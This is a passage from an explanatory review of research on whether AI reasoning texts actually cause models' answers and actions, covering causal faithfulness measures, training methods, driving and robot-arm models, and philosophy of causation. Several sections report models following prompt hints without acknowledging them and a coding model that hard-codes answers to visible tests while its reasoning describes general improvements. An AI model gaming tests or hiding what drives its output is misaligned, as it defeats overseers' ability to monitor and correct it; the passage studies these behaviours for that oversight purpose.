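KL-DE masks the prompt from the answer tokens, so a large value suggests that the prompt has a strong direct effect on the answer. KL-Nec masks the chain of thought from the answer tokens instead, so a large value suggests that the chain of thought is necessary for the answer.

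The *gradient* g_t for a token t is the rate at which the model's loss on the answer changes as the token's internal representation changes. The loss is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the sum of g_t over all tokens, and Grad-Nec is the chain of thought's share. If the gradients sum to 2 over the prompt, 7 over the chain of thought and 1 over the answer, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.7.

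Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. They used four larger language models to classify whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen as more faithful. The entropy and gradient measures did, but KL-Nec rated DeepSeek as more faithful, because cutting off the chain of thought changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's.

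Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased, but it may have correctly measured how much a model depends on its written reasoning, which is different from whether the model acknowledges a hint. The mask leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that openly follows the professor can go on following him after its reasoning is masked. The check also involves only two models, so an uninformative measure would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

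In a model that had become nearly certain of its answers, KL-DE varied sharply and irregularly with the small remaining uncertainty, while Grad-DE varied smoothly. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients, but they describe all of these measures as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests. A gradient shows how the answer responds to a slight disturbance of a token, and the answer may respond differently to a new sentence.

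### Training that weakens the direct route

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an update strengthens whatever produced a high-scoring answer, including any shortcut from the prompt. Jia and colleagues left the model's attempts and the scores as they were and changed only the update. They tried four versions:

- *Update mask:* answer tokens cannot draw on the prompt while the program computes the update.
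- *Gradient mask:* the model computes its answer normally, but the learning signal doesn't flow back through the attention links from answer to prompt.
- *CoT Gradient:* only the computation at chain-of-thought positions contributes to the update.
- *FACT:* the program distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that does most harm, so that the model learns to depend on it less.

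They first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with a hint of the form "A Stanford professor guessed", followed by a number that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model reached about 75% accuracy, the score it would get by always copying the hint. It followed wrong hints more and more often and seldom mentioned them. With each of the four changes, the model mentioned them much more often. With CoT Gradient, it also solved considerably more of the problems with wrong hints.

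The chain of thought might have mentioned the hint without the mention affecting the answer. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the hint's number, for instance by doubling it or flipping its sign, in either the prompt or the chain of thought, and compared how far each edit moved the answer. As ordinary training went on, edits to the prompt came to move the answer more than edits to the chain of thought did. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, edits to the chain of thought moved it at least about as much as edits to the prompt. FACT gave less consistent results. This is the paper's best evidence that the training made some of the hint's effect pass through the chain of thought, because it comes from changing the text.

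In another task, Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. With every kind of training, they learned to store the expected answers in a lookup table. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the table. In one example, the model wrote about general improvements such as error handling, then produced a program that returned a stored answer for each visible test. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the reasoning reveal the table much more often, while the gradient mask didn't. None of these methods stopped the cheating. Much of what the reasoning revealed was a draft of the lookup table, which lets an overseer catch the cheating but doesn't necessarily explain it.

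The effect also carried over to hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. Training with CoT Gradient didn't reduce accuracy on problems without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about as often as after ordinary training. But when it followed one, its reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, the model became less likely to reveal the hint as training continued.

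### Consistency between scene, reasoning and motion

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's driving without improving its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model from before and after such training. The model's paths often improved even when its reasoning was no better, or when neither version's reasoning matched the scene.

Their own driving model writes a rationale in three parts: a description of the scene, a justification for the manoeuvre, and a label such as "yield, lane keeping". It then produces a path of 24 points covering the next six seconds. Foutter and colleagues call a rationale mechanistically faithful if its parts are causal mediators, which they define as follows:

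p(a | do(z_k = z′_k), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z_K)]

Here a is the path, o is the camera image, z_k is part k of the rationale, z_<k is everything before it, and z_K is the last part. The average is over the later parts the car would write after z′_k replaces z_k. If an experimenter changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path must turn right, even if the car should go straight given the original image.

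The definition allows no direct effect, which seems too strict for driving. The label "nudge left" doesn't give the position of a parked van, so a car that worked out its path from the label alone couldn't tell how far to move. It might be more realistic to require that the text determine the choice of manoeuvre while the images supply the geometry.

Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to test for mediation during training, because that would mean repeatedly overwriting the text, so they check for consistency instead. A judge compares five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and label, label and path, and justification and path. A rationale counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks.

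They prove that a mechanistically faithful car always passes, given a perfect judge. In such a car, each part comes from the part before it, so the judge will find neighbouring parts consistent. The justification affects the path only through the label, so the content of the path must also be traceable to the justification. The converse is false, because a car can also pass if it computes its path directly from the images and writes a rationale that happens to fit.

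The proof assumes that each part follows from the *meaning* of the part before it. Suppose a car's controller turned right after every "turn left" and left after every "turn right". The text would completely determine the path, so the car would satisfy the equation but fail the consistency check at every turn. Consistency is therefore necessary only when the text acts through its ordinary meaning, which is presumably what an overseer wants.

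Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, to reward consistency. They collected 40,000 examples, some deliberately corrupted, for instance by swapping in the justification from another scene. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each pair in these examples as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio, a much smaller model, learned to predict Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Its reward adds up the log probabilities that each pair is consistent, so one bad pair can outweigh four good ones.

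The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after reinforcement learning on scenes from the United States.

| What the training rewarded | Average distance from expert's path | Fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that predicts the model's own path | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| Reasoning that predicts it better than swapped reasoning does | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
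| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Rewarding reasoning that predicts the action made it slightly less consistent than it had been before training. That reward is based on

log p(a | o, z) − log p(a | o)

which is the increase in the model's confidence in its own path when it has the rationale z as well as the image. Like the information-based rewards for language models, it doesn't depend on whether a person would see any connection between the text and the action. The share of paths that fitted their justification fell from 43.2% to 38.0%.

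Pinocchio's consistency score of 61.4% doesn't show that the text affects the car's path. Consistency scores are observational, because the judge sees only the image, the text and the path that the car produced, and nobody changes the text to see whether the path changes. The action-predictive reward is closer to an intervention, since it compares the path's probability with and without the text. Training on it may have increased the text's influence while weakening the connection between the text's meaning and the path. Pinocchio also had an advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on Gemini's labels and Gemini judged the results.

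Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 images to test how the models responded. Gemini judged whether the reasoning and the path both responded appropriately and were consistent with each other. The Pinocchio-trained model succeeded in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. Because the test edits the image and not the reasoning text, a model could also pass if the hazard affected its reasoning and its path separately.

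### The words or the computation behind them

At every position in a chain of thought, a transformer computes a word and also internal states, which are lists of numbers it can use when computing later tokens. These states depend on the prompt as well as on the words in the chain of thought. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is B, and the model begins "Let us consider each option in turn." The states computed during that sentence may carry information about B even though the words don't.

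Whether the hint's influence through those states counts as direct or indirect depends on the experiment. If a researcher pastes the sentence after a prompt without the hint, the model computes new states that the hint hasn't influenced. The sentence then seems to carry none of the effect, so the influence counts as direct. If the researcher leaves the hint in place and masks the prompt only while the model answers, the old states remain available. The model may still answer B, and the same influence counts as indirect. An overseer reads only the words, so pasting better shows what an overseer could learn.

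*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit of masking. It defines a chain of thought as faithful if the answer is independent of the instruction once the text is known. But it proves only the weaker result that, under its mask, the answer does not depend directly on the instruction once the *states* at the reasoning positions are fixed.

Wang and colleagues combined the mask with training examples, such as ones in which the reasoning leads to a wrong answer and the model has to give that answer. On easy science questions, replacing the question while keeping the reasoning changed 36% of the original Llama model's answers, but only 0.2% after the training and masking. On true-or-false questions, where the mask left the statement being judged visible, the figure rose from 38% to 48%. They also tried deleting the question, so that the model had to answer from the words of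 the reasoning alone. The model was less accurate than with the mask and scored lower on faithfulness. The states may contain something useful that the words lack, though the model may also have done worse because a chain of thought without a question is an unusual input.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Its experiments took the hidden state at a single token of a written solution to a school mathematics problem and inserted it into a run where the model had to answer the same problem immediately. This sometimes led the model to the right answer, even when the written solution was wrong. States at verbs and names produced correct reasoning more often than states at numbers and symbols. So a state can contain enough information to solve a problem that the accompanying text gets wrong. But in those cases the model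 evidently hadn't used that information properly in the original run, because its answer there was wrong.

The CoT Mediation Index takes these states as the mediator. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replace the states at the reasoning positions, one layer at a time, with states from a run without a chain of thought. They record the drop in the log-probability of the answer, then do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. The index for a layer is

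CMI = (drop at reasoning positions − drop at other positions) / (sum of the two drops)

with negative values and very small drops counted as 0. If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.5. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the average over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and 0 for Qwen3-4B. A low value doesn't prove that the model bypassed its reasoning. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, an earlier layer may already have copied the relevant information from the reasoning to other positions, where replacing the reasoning states no longer affects it.

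*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that readers shouldn't treat reasoning tokens as an English explanation. A model produces each token in a separate pass, and the tokens written so far allow a computation to continue from one pass to the next. On this view, the tokens could be essential to the answer even if their ordinary meaning were a poor guide to the computation. But paraphrasing the reasoning had little effect in Lanham and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the meaning often matters more than the exact tokens.

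Written reasoning can also affect a model's answers more than wordless reasoning does. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) compares models that reason about images in written descriptions with models that reason in latent tokens, which are internal vectors with no words attached. The latent tokens had much less influence on the answers. When another model rewrote the descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, accuracy fell well below random guessing. A model merely confused by the new text would have scored near chance, so this one must often have followed the false description.

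## When changing the rationale changes nothing although it was a cause

A rationale can cause an action even if editing the rationale leaves the action unchanged, because the action may have a backup cause. Many systems that write rationales have such a backup, since they can still draw on the prompt or the camera images when they act. An experimenter who sees the same action after an edit and concludes that the rationale had no effect is applying the but-for test that lawyers use, which counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first.

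### Two causes for one effect

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would have burned down the whole forest, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. If either arsonist had stayed at home, the forest would still have burned, so by the but-for test neither match caused the fire.

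In a case of preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. The other sees her pull the trigger and doesn't shoot, but he would have killed the dictator if she hadn't fired. Her shot plainly caused the dictator's death, even though he would have died without it.

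In *Causation*, David Lewis (1973) handled preemption by looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The bullet would not have been in the air if the first assassin hadn't taken aim. By the time it was in the air, the second assassin had stood down, so the dictator would have lived without it. No such chain runs from the second assassin to the death. Lewis left overdetermination out of his theory because he had no firm opinion about which of the two factors to call a cause.

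The chain disappears if both causes are already under way. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway.

### Holding the backup fixed

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) keeps the but-for test but lets us hold other facts fixed as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle breaks without it whichever other facts we hold fixed.

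The same definition applies to a rationale r that a system wrote on a particular occasion before it took action a. The rationale caused the action if, for some other rationale r′ and some set W of other variables,

A(do(R = r′, W = w)) ≠ a

where w stands for the values those variables actually had on that occasion. If W is empty, this is the ordinary editing test. Halpern also requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous, so that dropping a match and sneezing doesn't count as the cause of a fire.

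Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a single cup on it. It writes the plan "I will pick up the cup". Its controller follows the plan if the object in it is within reach. Otherwise, a backup program picks up the nearest object in the camera image. An experimenter changes "cup" to "plate" in the plan, but there is no plate on the table.

| | Signal from plan | Signal from backup | Arm picks up |
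|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | Cup | None | Cup |
| Plan changed to "plate" | None | Cup | Cup |
| Plan changed to "plate", backup held at "none" | None | None | Nothing |
| Original plan, backup switched off | Cup | None | Cup |

The edit changes nothing, although the plan steered the arm in the original run. Holding the backup at its actual value reveals the plan's role, because the arm then stops when the plan is wrong. Switching off the backup, as in the last row, makes no difference whichever other facts are held fixed, so the backup didn't cause the movement.

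Some rationales still don't count as causes under this definition. The hospital robot's screen and wheels both follow a hidden coin. If we hold the coin at "left" and type "right" on the screen, the wheels still go left.

A second arm might receive both signals at once and move if either arrives, as in the arsonists' case. The backup's actual value is now "cup", so if we hold it there and edit the plan, the arm still moves. Under Halpern's definition, the plan and the backup are a cause only as a pair, and each is "part of a cause". Under the earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl, each is a cause, because that definition also lets us suppose that the other signal never arrived. Under either definition, an experimenter can detect the plan's role only by changing the plan and the backup signal together.

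### Choosing what to hold fixed

We have to decide which facts may be supposed away, and that decision can change what counts as a cause. If we could suppose away anything, Billy's throw would count as a cause too, since the bottle's breaking would have depended on it had Suzy not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore want to allow only suppositions that leave the process that actually produced the effect undisturbed.

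Whether an action counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model uses. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives. If the model has one variable for which track the train took, flipping the switch didn't cause the arrival. If it has separate variables for "on the left track" and "on the right track", we can hold the first at "no" and leave the switch unflipped. Flipping the switch then counts as a cause, because without it the train is on neither track and never arrives.

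Halpern appeals to what is normal in the train case, because a train that isn't on the track its switch is set to is stranger than anything in the original story. Halpern (2008) had already concluded, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, that the equations of a causal model don't settle what caused what without some account of what normally happens. Halpern and Pearl think it is an advantage that causal claims depend on a model, because the argument is then about whether the model is a good one.

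For the robot arm, the third row of the table describes a backup that stays inactive just when the arm needs it. An engineer who built the backup as a separate program can easily switch it off. But if a single neural network combines the text and the image, there is no labelled "backup signal" to hold fixed. A researcher could stop the image from influencing the action, swap in a different image, or copy in internal activity from the original run. These interventions hold different things fixed and may give different answers. For instance, the copied activity might already contain information from the original plan, in which case holding it fixed would hide the plan's effect.

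It is often easier to choose a situation where the backup can't help. If the picture doesn't reveal the goal and the instruction is wrong, only the rationale can point the robot to the right object. This test can show that the rationale can steer the robot in the new situation, but not that it did so in the old one.

### Renaming the object

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. Every ten steps, the model writes a few sentences about the scene and its next movement, then produces ten motor commands based on the camera image, the user's instruction and its own text.

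The robot worked on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks such as turning on a stove or putting a bowl on a plate. All ten take place in the same scene with the same objects, so the image doesn't reveal which task the robot is supposed to do. Trinh and colleagues used a program that replaces each object's name with another from a fixed list wherever it occurs. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes in each of four conditions:

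| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | Written by the model from the renamed instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

For the last condition, the researchers had the model write its reasoning from the correct instruction and the current image, then pasted this text beside the wrong instruction. The correct goal could reach the motor commands only through the pasted text. Success was 47.8 percentage points higher than in the third condition, with gains on all ten tasks. It rose from 3.3% to 90.0% on "turn on the stove", but only from 0% to 10.0% on "put the wine bottle on the rack".

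The four conditions also show how redundancy hides an effect. Correct names in the reasoning raised success by 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong, but by only 20.8 when it was right, because the robot could often succeed without them. An experimenter who edited only the reasoning would have found less than half of the effect. Success fell by 20.8 points when only the reasoning was wrong and by 38.0 when only the instruction was wrong. Those drops add up to 58.8 points, but success fell by 85.8 when both were wrong. The 27-point difference suggests that either text alone would have been enough in at least a quarter of the episodes.

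Trinh and colleagues hypothesized that the reasoning, not the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. Before running the last condition, they predicted that success would fall only 5 to 15 points below normal. It fell 38.0 points below, which refuted the hypothesis. Some of the shortfall may come from the instruction's own influence and some from the difficulty of acting on two conflicting texts.

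Pasting in text could also have affected the sizes of these differences, because it left duplicate markers around the reasoning in the second and fourth conditions. Nobody measured how these markers affected success. But they contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why the robot moved towards the right one.

Five recorded episodes resemble the example of the arm with the cup. In each, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the program had put an object other than the stove in the robot's reasoning. When the reasoning named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, the robot turned on the stove. In the other two episodes it named cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for the cream cheese and failed. Five episodes of one task are weak evidence, but they suggest that the robot may follow the instruction instead when its reasoning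 names something it can't find.

Elsewhere in the LIBERO collection, more of the task can be inferred from the scene. In one set, for example, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and language only specifies which of two identical bowls to use. In an earlier version of the software, renaming objects in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the three other sets.

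### Correcting what the robot says about the scene

A second experiment on DeepThinkVLA seems to suggest the opposite. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested whether correcting a robot's reasoning as it writes would improve its behaviour. They trained a separate model to predict, from the camera images and the text so far, whether the finished reasoning would be correct. When that looks unlikely, their method, TRUST, makes the robot's model more likely to pick words that lead to correct reasoning. The robot's model doesn't change, so differences in its behaviour come from the text.

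With DeepThinkVLA, the text became much more accurate. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by a language model, and the share for claims about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success over 1,509 episodes barely changed, going from 78.86% to 78.26%. The new text did change the outcome of individual episodes, since 68 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures.

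Karnik and colleagues then replaced the reasoning directly in 100 episodes. In some runs they inverted one kind of claim, for instance changing "grasp" to "release", and in others they used gibberish or no text. The last column gives the share of edited stretches of movement in which the gripper command differed from the original run.

| Text | Task success | Gripper command differed |
|---|---|---|
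| The model's own | 86% | |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp state inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identity inverted | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Action choice inverted | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. If the robot acted on the meaning of its text, inverting the stated action should have had an especially large effect on the gripper, but the inversion changed fewer commands than gibberish did. The changes may also be weak evidence about the text's effect, because once two runs diverge slightly, the arm reaches the same point at different times, and its commands can differ for that reason alone.

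The two papers tested different edits in different conditions, so their results are mostly compatible. Trinh and colleagues got their largest effect by pairing correct reasoning with a wrong instruction, whereas Karnik and colleagues always left the instruction correct. Trinh and colleagues also changed the name of the goal, which the image didn't reveal, while many of the claims Karnik and colleagues corrected were about things the cameras could show, such as whether the gripper held a pot. Only 390 of the 1,509 episodes came from the LIBERO-Goal tasks, where renaming had mattered most.

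When Trinh and colleagues renamed objects, success fell by about 8 points on average across the four sets of tasks. But when Karnik and colleagues inverted object identities, success rose by 1 point, with a 95% interval from a 5-point fall to a 7-point rise. The renaming may have been the stronger edit, because the program changed every mention of every object, including in the sentence that stated the goal.

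The claims about grasping might still be a redundant cause, with the cameras as backup. An experimenter could test this by hiding the gripper from the cameras and then inverting the claims. If the gripper now moved to match the text, the original null result would have been due to redundancy.

However, one of Karnik and colleagues' findings doesn't look like redundancy. When the unsteered model's text mentioned releasing an object, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. If the text and the images had both been influencing the gripper in the same direction, it should have opened more often than it closed. Karnik and colleagues found these statements by searching for keywords, so some may have described a later step, but the result is still evidence that the text often had no effect on the gripper.

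The same method had more effect on driving. In one scene, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 model approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text gave the green light for traffic going straight as a reason to accelerate. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this with text that identified the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop.

TRUST raised the share of correct driving rationales from 75.9% to 90.0%. Karnik and colleagues looked at the 300 simulated drives, out of 888, in which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Collisions on these drives fell from 46 to 32. A car that did badly once may do better on a second attempt by chance, but a rival method that chose the best of four rationales still had 46 collisions on the same drives. On the other 588 drives, collisions rose from 98 to 104.

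On the 300 difficult drives, steering also increased the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after such statements grew from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. If those totals cover all the statements, the average loss after each one was less than a hundredth of a metre per second. With an effect that small, the collisions and the path in the traffic-light scene are better evidence that the text affects the car.

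### Decorative steps

Redundancy can also occur within a single chain of thought. A language model may work out that 12 × 4 is 48 and then write "Check: 4 × 12 = 48". If an experimenter changes the check to "4 × 12 = 50", the model will probably still answer 48, because it can use the earlier line. If the earlier line had been wrong, the original check might have led the model to the right answer.

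Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score for this problem. They call a step true thinking if it affects the answer and decorative if it has almost no effect. They test each step as follows:

1. They cut the chain of thought off after the step, add "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives its original answer.
2. They change the numbers in the step by up to 3 and measure the probability again. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it.
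3. They change the numbers in all the earlier steps and repeat both measurements.

Let p be the probability of the original answer with the step intact and p′ the probability with it altered. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is

TTS = ½ (|p − p′| with earlier steps intact + |p − p′| with earlier steps altered)

Suppose altering the check on 12 × 4 lowers the probability of answering 48 from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier line is right, and from 0.70 to 0.10 when that line is wrong. The score is the average of the two differences, ½ × (0.01 + 0.60), or about 0.31. A test that left the earlier line alone would have shown a difference of only 0.01, making the check look irrelevant to the answer.

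The second half of the score measures what a step could contribute if the others failed, like what one arsonist's match would have done if the other had never been lit. This supposes something that didn't happen, which Halpern and Pearl allow but Halpern's later definition doesn't.

Zhao and colleagues found that many steps scored close to zero on either half. On a standard set of math problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with around a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Decorative steps were mixed in with influential ones, and some looked like careful checking. In one trigonometry problem, changing the numbers in a verification step changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

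When given only the highest-scoring half of the steps, the model solved nearly as many problems as before. Removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced the number it solved. Removing the low-scoring steps together gives stronger evidence than testing them one by one, because it rules out that they were backing each other up. However, the remaining steps could still have been backing up the removed ones.

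Two features of the test could make a step look more decorative than it is. The original question stays in place, so a model that can recompute the answer from the question can still do so when all the earlier steps are wrong. The model also has to answer immediately after the step. A sentence such as "let x be the length of the side" may have little effect on the answer at that point, but it may shape everything the model writes next. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal routes and describe it as a probe, not a definitive account of the model's reasoning.

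### What a null result supports

If editing a rationale produces no detectable change, the experimenter has learned only that this edit had no effect on this outcome larger than the margin of error while everything else was held fixed. In the substitution tests on DeepThinkVLA, that margin was about 10 percentage points of task success in either direction.

Describing the outcome in more detail may reveal an effect that we would miss if we recorded only success or failure. In a later theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis proposed that one event influences another if changing when and how the first happens would change when and how the second happens. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have shattered a little differently, but a lighter rock from Billy would have made no difference. Similarly, changing "pick up the cup by the handle" to "pick up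 the cup by the rim" might change the robot's grip even though it picks up the cup either way. But this standard can count too many things as causes. Rain in December may delay a forest fire from January to February, but most people wouldn't say that the rain caused the fire.

How much a null result matters depends on what the overseer wants to do. An overseer who hopes to correct a robot by rewriting its text needs to know whether this works while the robot still has its cameras and the instruction. If it doesn't, the overseer can't use the text to control the robot, even if the text was a redundant cause of the original movement.

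If an investigator edits only the text and the arm still reaches for the cup, she can't tell whether the rationale had no effect or whether it caused the original reach and something else produced the same action after the edit. To find out, she has to identify what else could have sent the arm there, such as the image or the instruction, remove or change them, and edit the text again. If the arm still reaches for the cup when neither the image nor the instruction points to it, she has good evidence that the text wasn't steering it.

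## When the text moves the action but its meaning does not

If changing a robot's text changes where its arm reaches, then the text affects the movement, but its meaning may not. The neural network could be responding to the text's length or vocabulary. Interventional faithfulness requires a content effect, which is an effect that a rationale has because of what it means. Recording only whether the action changed doesn't test for this.

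Even when changing the text changes the action to match, the text's meaning may not have caused the change. Suppose a hospital robot's wheel controller counts the characters on the screen, including spaces, and turns left if there are 15 or fewer and right if there are more. "I am going left" has 15 characters and "I am going right" has 16, so a technician who types one and then the other will see the robot turn to match both times. But if she types "I'm going right", which has 15 characters, the robot turns left.

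### Having a reason and acting for it

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out a similar problem with people. Someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without having done it for that reason. Suppose Maria walks to work, knowing that the walk is good for her heart and that it takes her past a café that serves a good breakfast. Either fact would give her a reason to walk, but she may have walked only for the breakfast.

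Davidson argued that Maria walked *because* of the breakfast, in the ordinary causal sense. Many philosophers at the time held that a reason explains an action by making it intelligible, and that this has nothing to do with causes. Davidson replied that Maria's two reasons make her walk equally intelligible, so intelligibility can't distinguish the reason she acted for from the one she merely had. He challenged anyone who disagreed to say what else "because" could mean here.

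Carl Ginet answers the challenge in *On Action* (1990) by arguing that Maria's reason depends on what she intends while she is walking. If she intends the walk to get her to breakfast, then she is walking for breakfast, whether or not the wish for breakfast caused her to set out. A defender of Davidson can reply that the intention has to make some difference to what she does. If somebody were moving her legs by remote control, she might intend every step and still not be walking for breakfast. Ginet's account is also hard to apply to a machine, because an experimenter can't assume that the machine has intentions about what it is doing.

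Davidson himself saw that causation was not enough. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish was a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason, because he never chose to. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

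The content of the climber's wish mattered, since a wish for lunch wouldn't have unnerved him. But the wish affected his action by unnerving him, not by giving him a reason to act. A driving model could have a similar fault. Suppose a car slows whenever the word "pedestrian" appears in its text. It will slow after "stop for the pedestrian", which looks like an effect of the content, but it will also slow after "there is no pedestrian".

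Davidson doubted that anyone could define, in general, the right kind of causal route from a reason to an action. But an experimenter can vary meaning and wording separately across many texts and check whether the action changes with the meaning or with the wording.

### A car that speeds up when its text calls for a stop

In June 2026, researchers published experiments of this kind on three driving models: ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5. They used CARLA, a driving simulator.

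Before it plans a path, ORION writes a description of the scene, a list of the important objects, and a recommended manoeuvre with reasons. It then processes these texts together with the camera images, and an action head produces the path. The researchers replaced the three texts just before this last stage and recorded how much the path's length changed.

Inserting text into a model might change its output regardless of the text's content. As a control, the researchers first removed each model's own text and reinserted it by the same procedure. With the random draws held fixed, ORION's path moved by less than 2 millimetres, and the paths of the two Alpamayo models didn't move at all. Any larger change after inserting a different text must therefore come from the text itself.

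The table shows the average change in ORION's planned path three seconds ahead, on two roads with no obstacles. A negative number means a shorter path, and so a slower car.

| Inserted text | City road | Suburban road |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text, put back | 0.00 m | 0.00 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.19 m | +0.09 m |
| Stop for an animal | +0.21 m | +0.12 m |
| Stop for a red light | +0.22 m | +0.13 m |
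| Accelerate | +0.17 m | +0.12 m |
| A text that ORION once wrote on the city road | −0.43 m | −0.31 m |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m | −0.24 m |
| "Depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m | −1.14 m |
| "Depicts", 150 times in each piece | −3.72 m | −5.32 m |

Every call to stop made the path slightly longer. A text that ORION had once written made the path shorter, although it recommends keeping the same speed. On the city road, shuffling the words of that text hardly changed the shortening, and replacing every word with "depicts" nearly doubled it.

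Length seems to explain much of this. On the city road, three repetitions of "depicts" in each piece of text lengthened the path by 23 centimetres, while 100 repetitions shortened it by 1.22 metres. But length can't explain all of it, because another text that recommended keeping the same speed was nearly as long as ORION's and lengthened the path by 22 centimetres.

The shuffled text is weaker evidence than the calls to stop, because a reader could still guess the recommendation from the jumbled words "clear", "maintain" and "speed". The meaning of the calls to stop is plain, and the path changed in the opposite direction.

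The researchers also let ORION drive three times with each text inserted at every step. It averaged 6.45 metres per second with its own text, 8.17 with the text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, and 3.53 with 150 repetitions of "depicts". The maximum in the simulation was 8.5.

The researchers call ORION's chain of thought epiphenomenal, a philosophical term for a by-product with no effects of its own. Strictly speaking, this is true only of the text's meaning. The text itself can cut the car's speed nearly in half, so a test that measured only whether the text affects the driving would have shown a large effect.

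### Why ORION's text matched its driving

Before inserting any text, the researchers measured how often each model's stated intention matched its motion, and ORION scored highest of the three.

To compute this match, the researchers had three language models classify the intention in each rationale and took the majority label. A human who labelled 200 rationales agreed with the models almost perfectly. The researchers then compared the car's current speed with the speed its planned path called for. Both the text and the motion can be ambiguous, so they gave each a set of possible meanings and counted a match if the two sets overlapped.

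Suppose a car is travelling at 6 metres per second and the recommendation in its text is to maintain speed. At that speed, the recommendation counts as "maintain" or "accelerate". If the path requires a speed of 5.8 metres per second, a drop of about 3%, the motion counts as "maintain" or "decelerate". Both include "maintain", so they match. The researchers averaged the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light wouldn't dominate the score.

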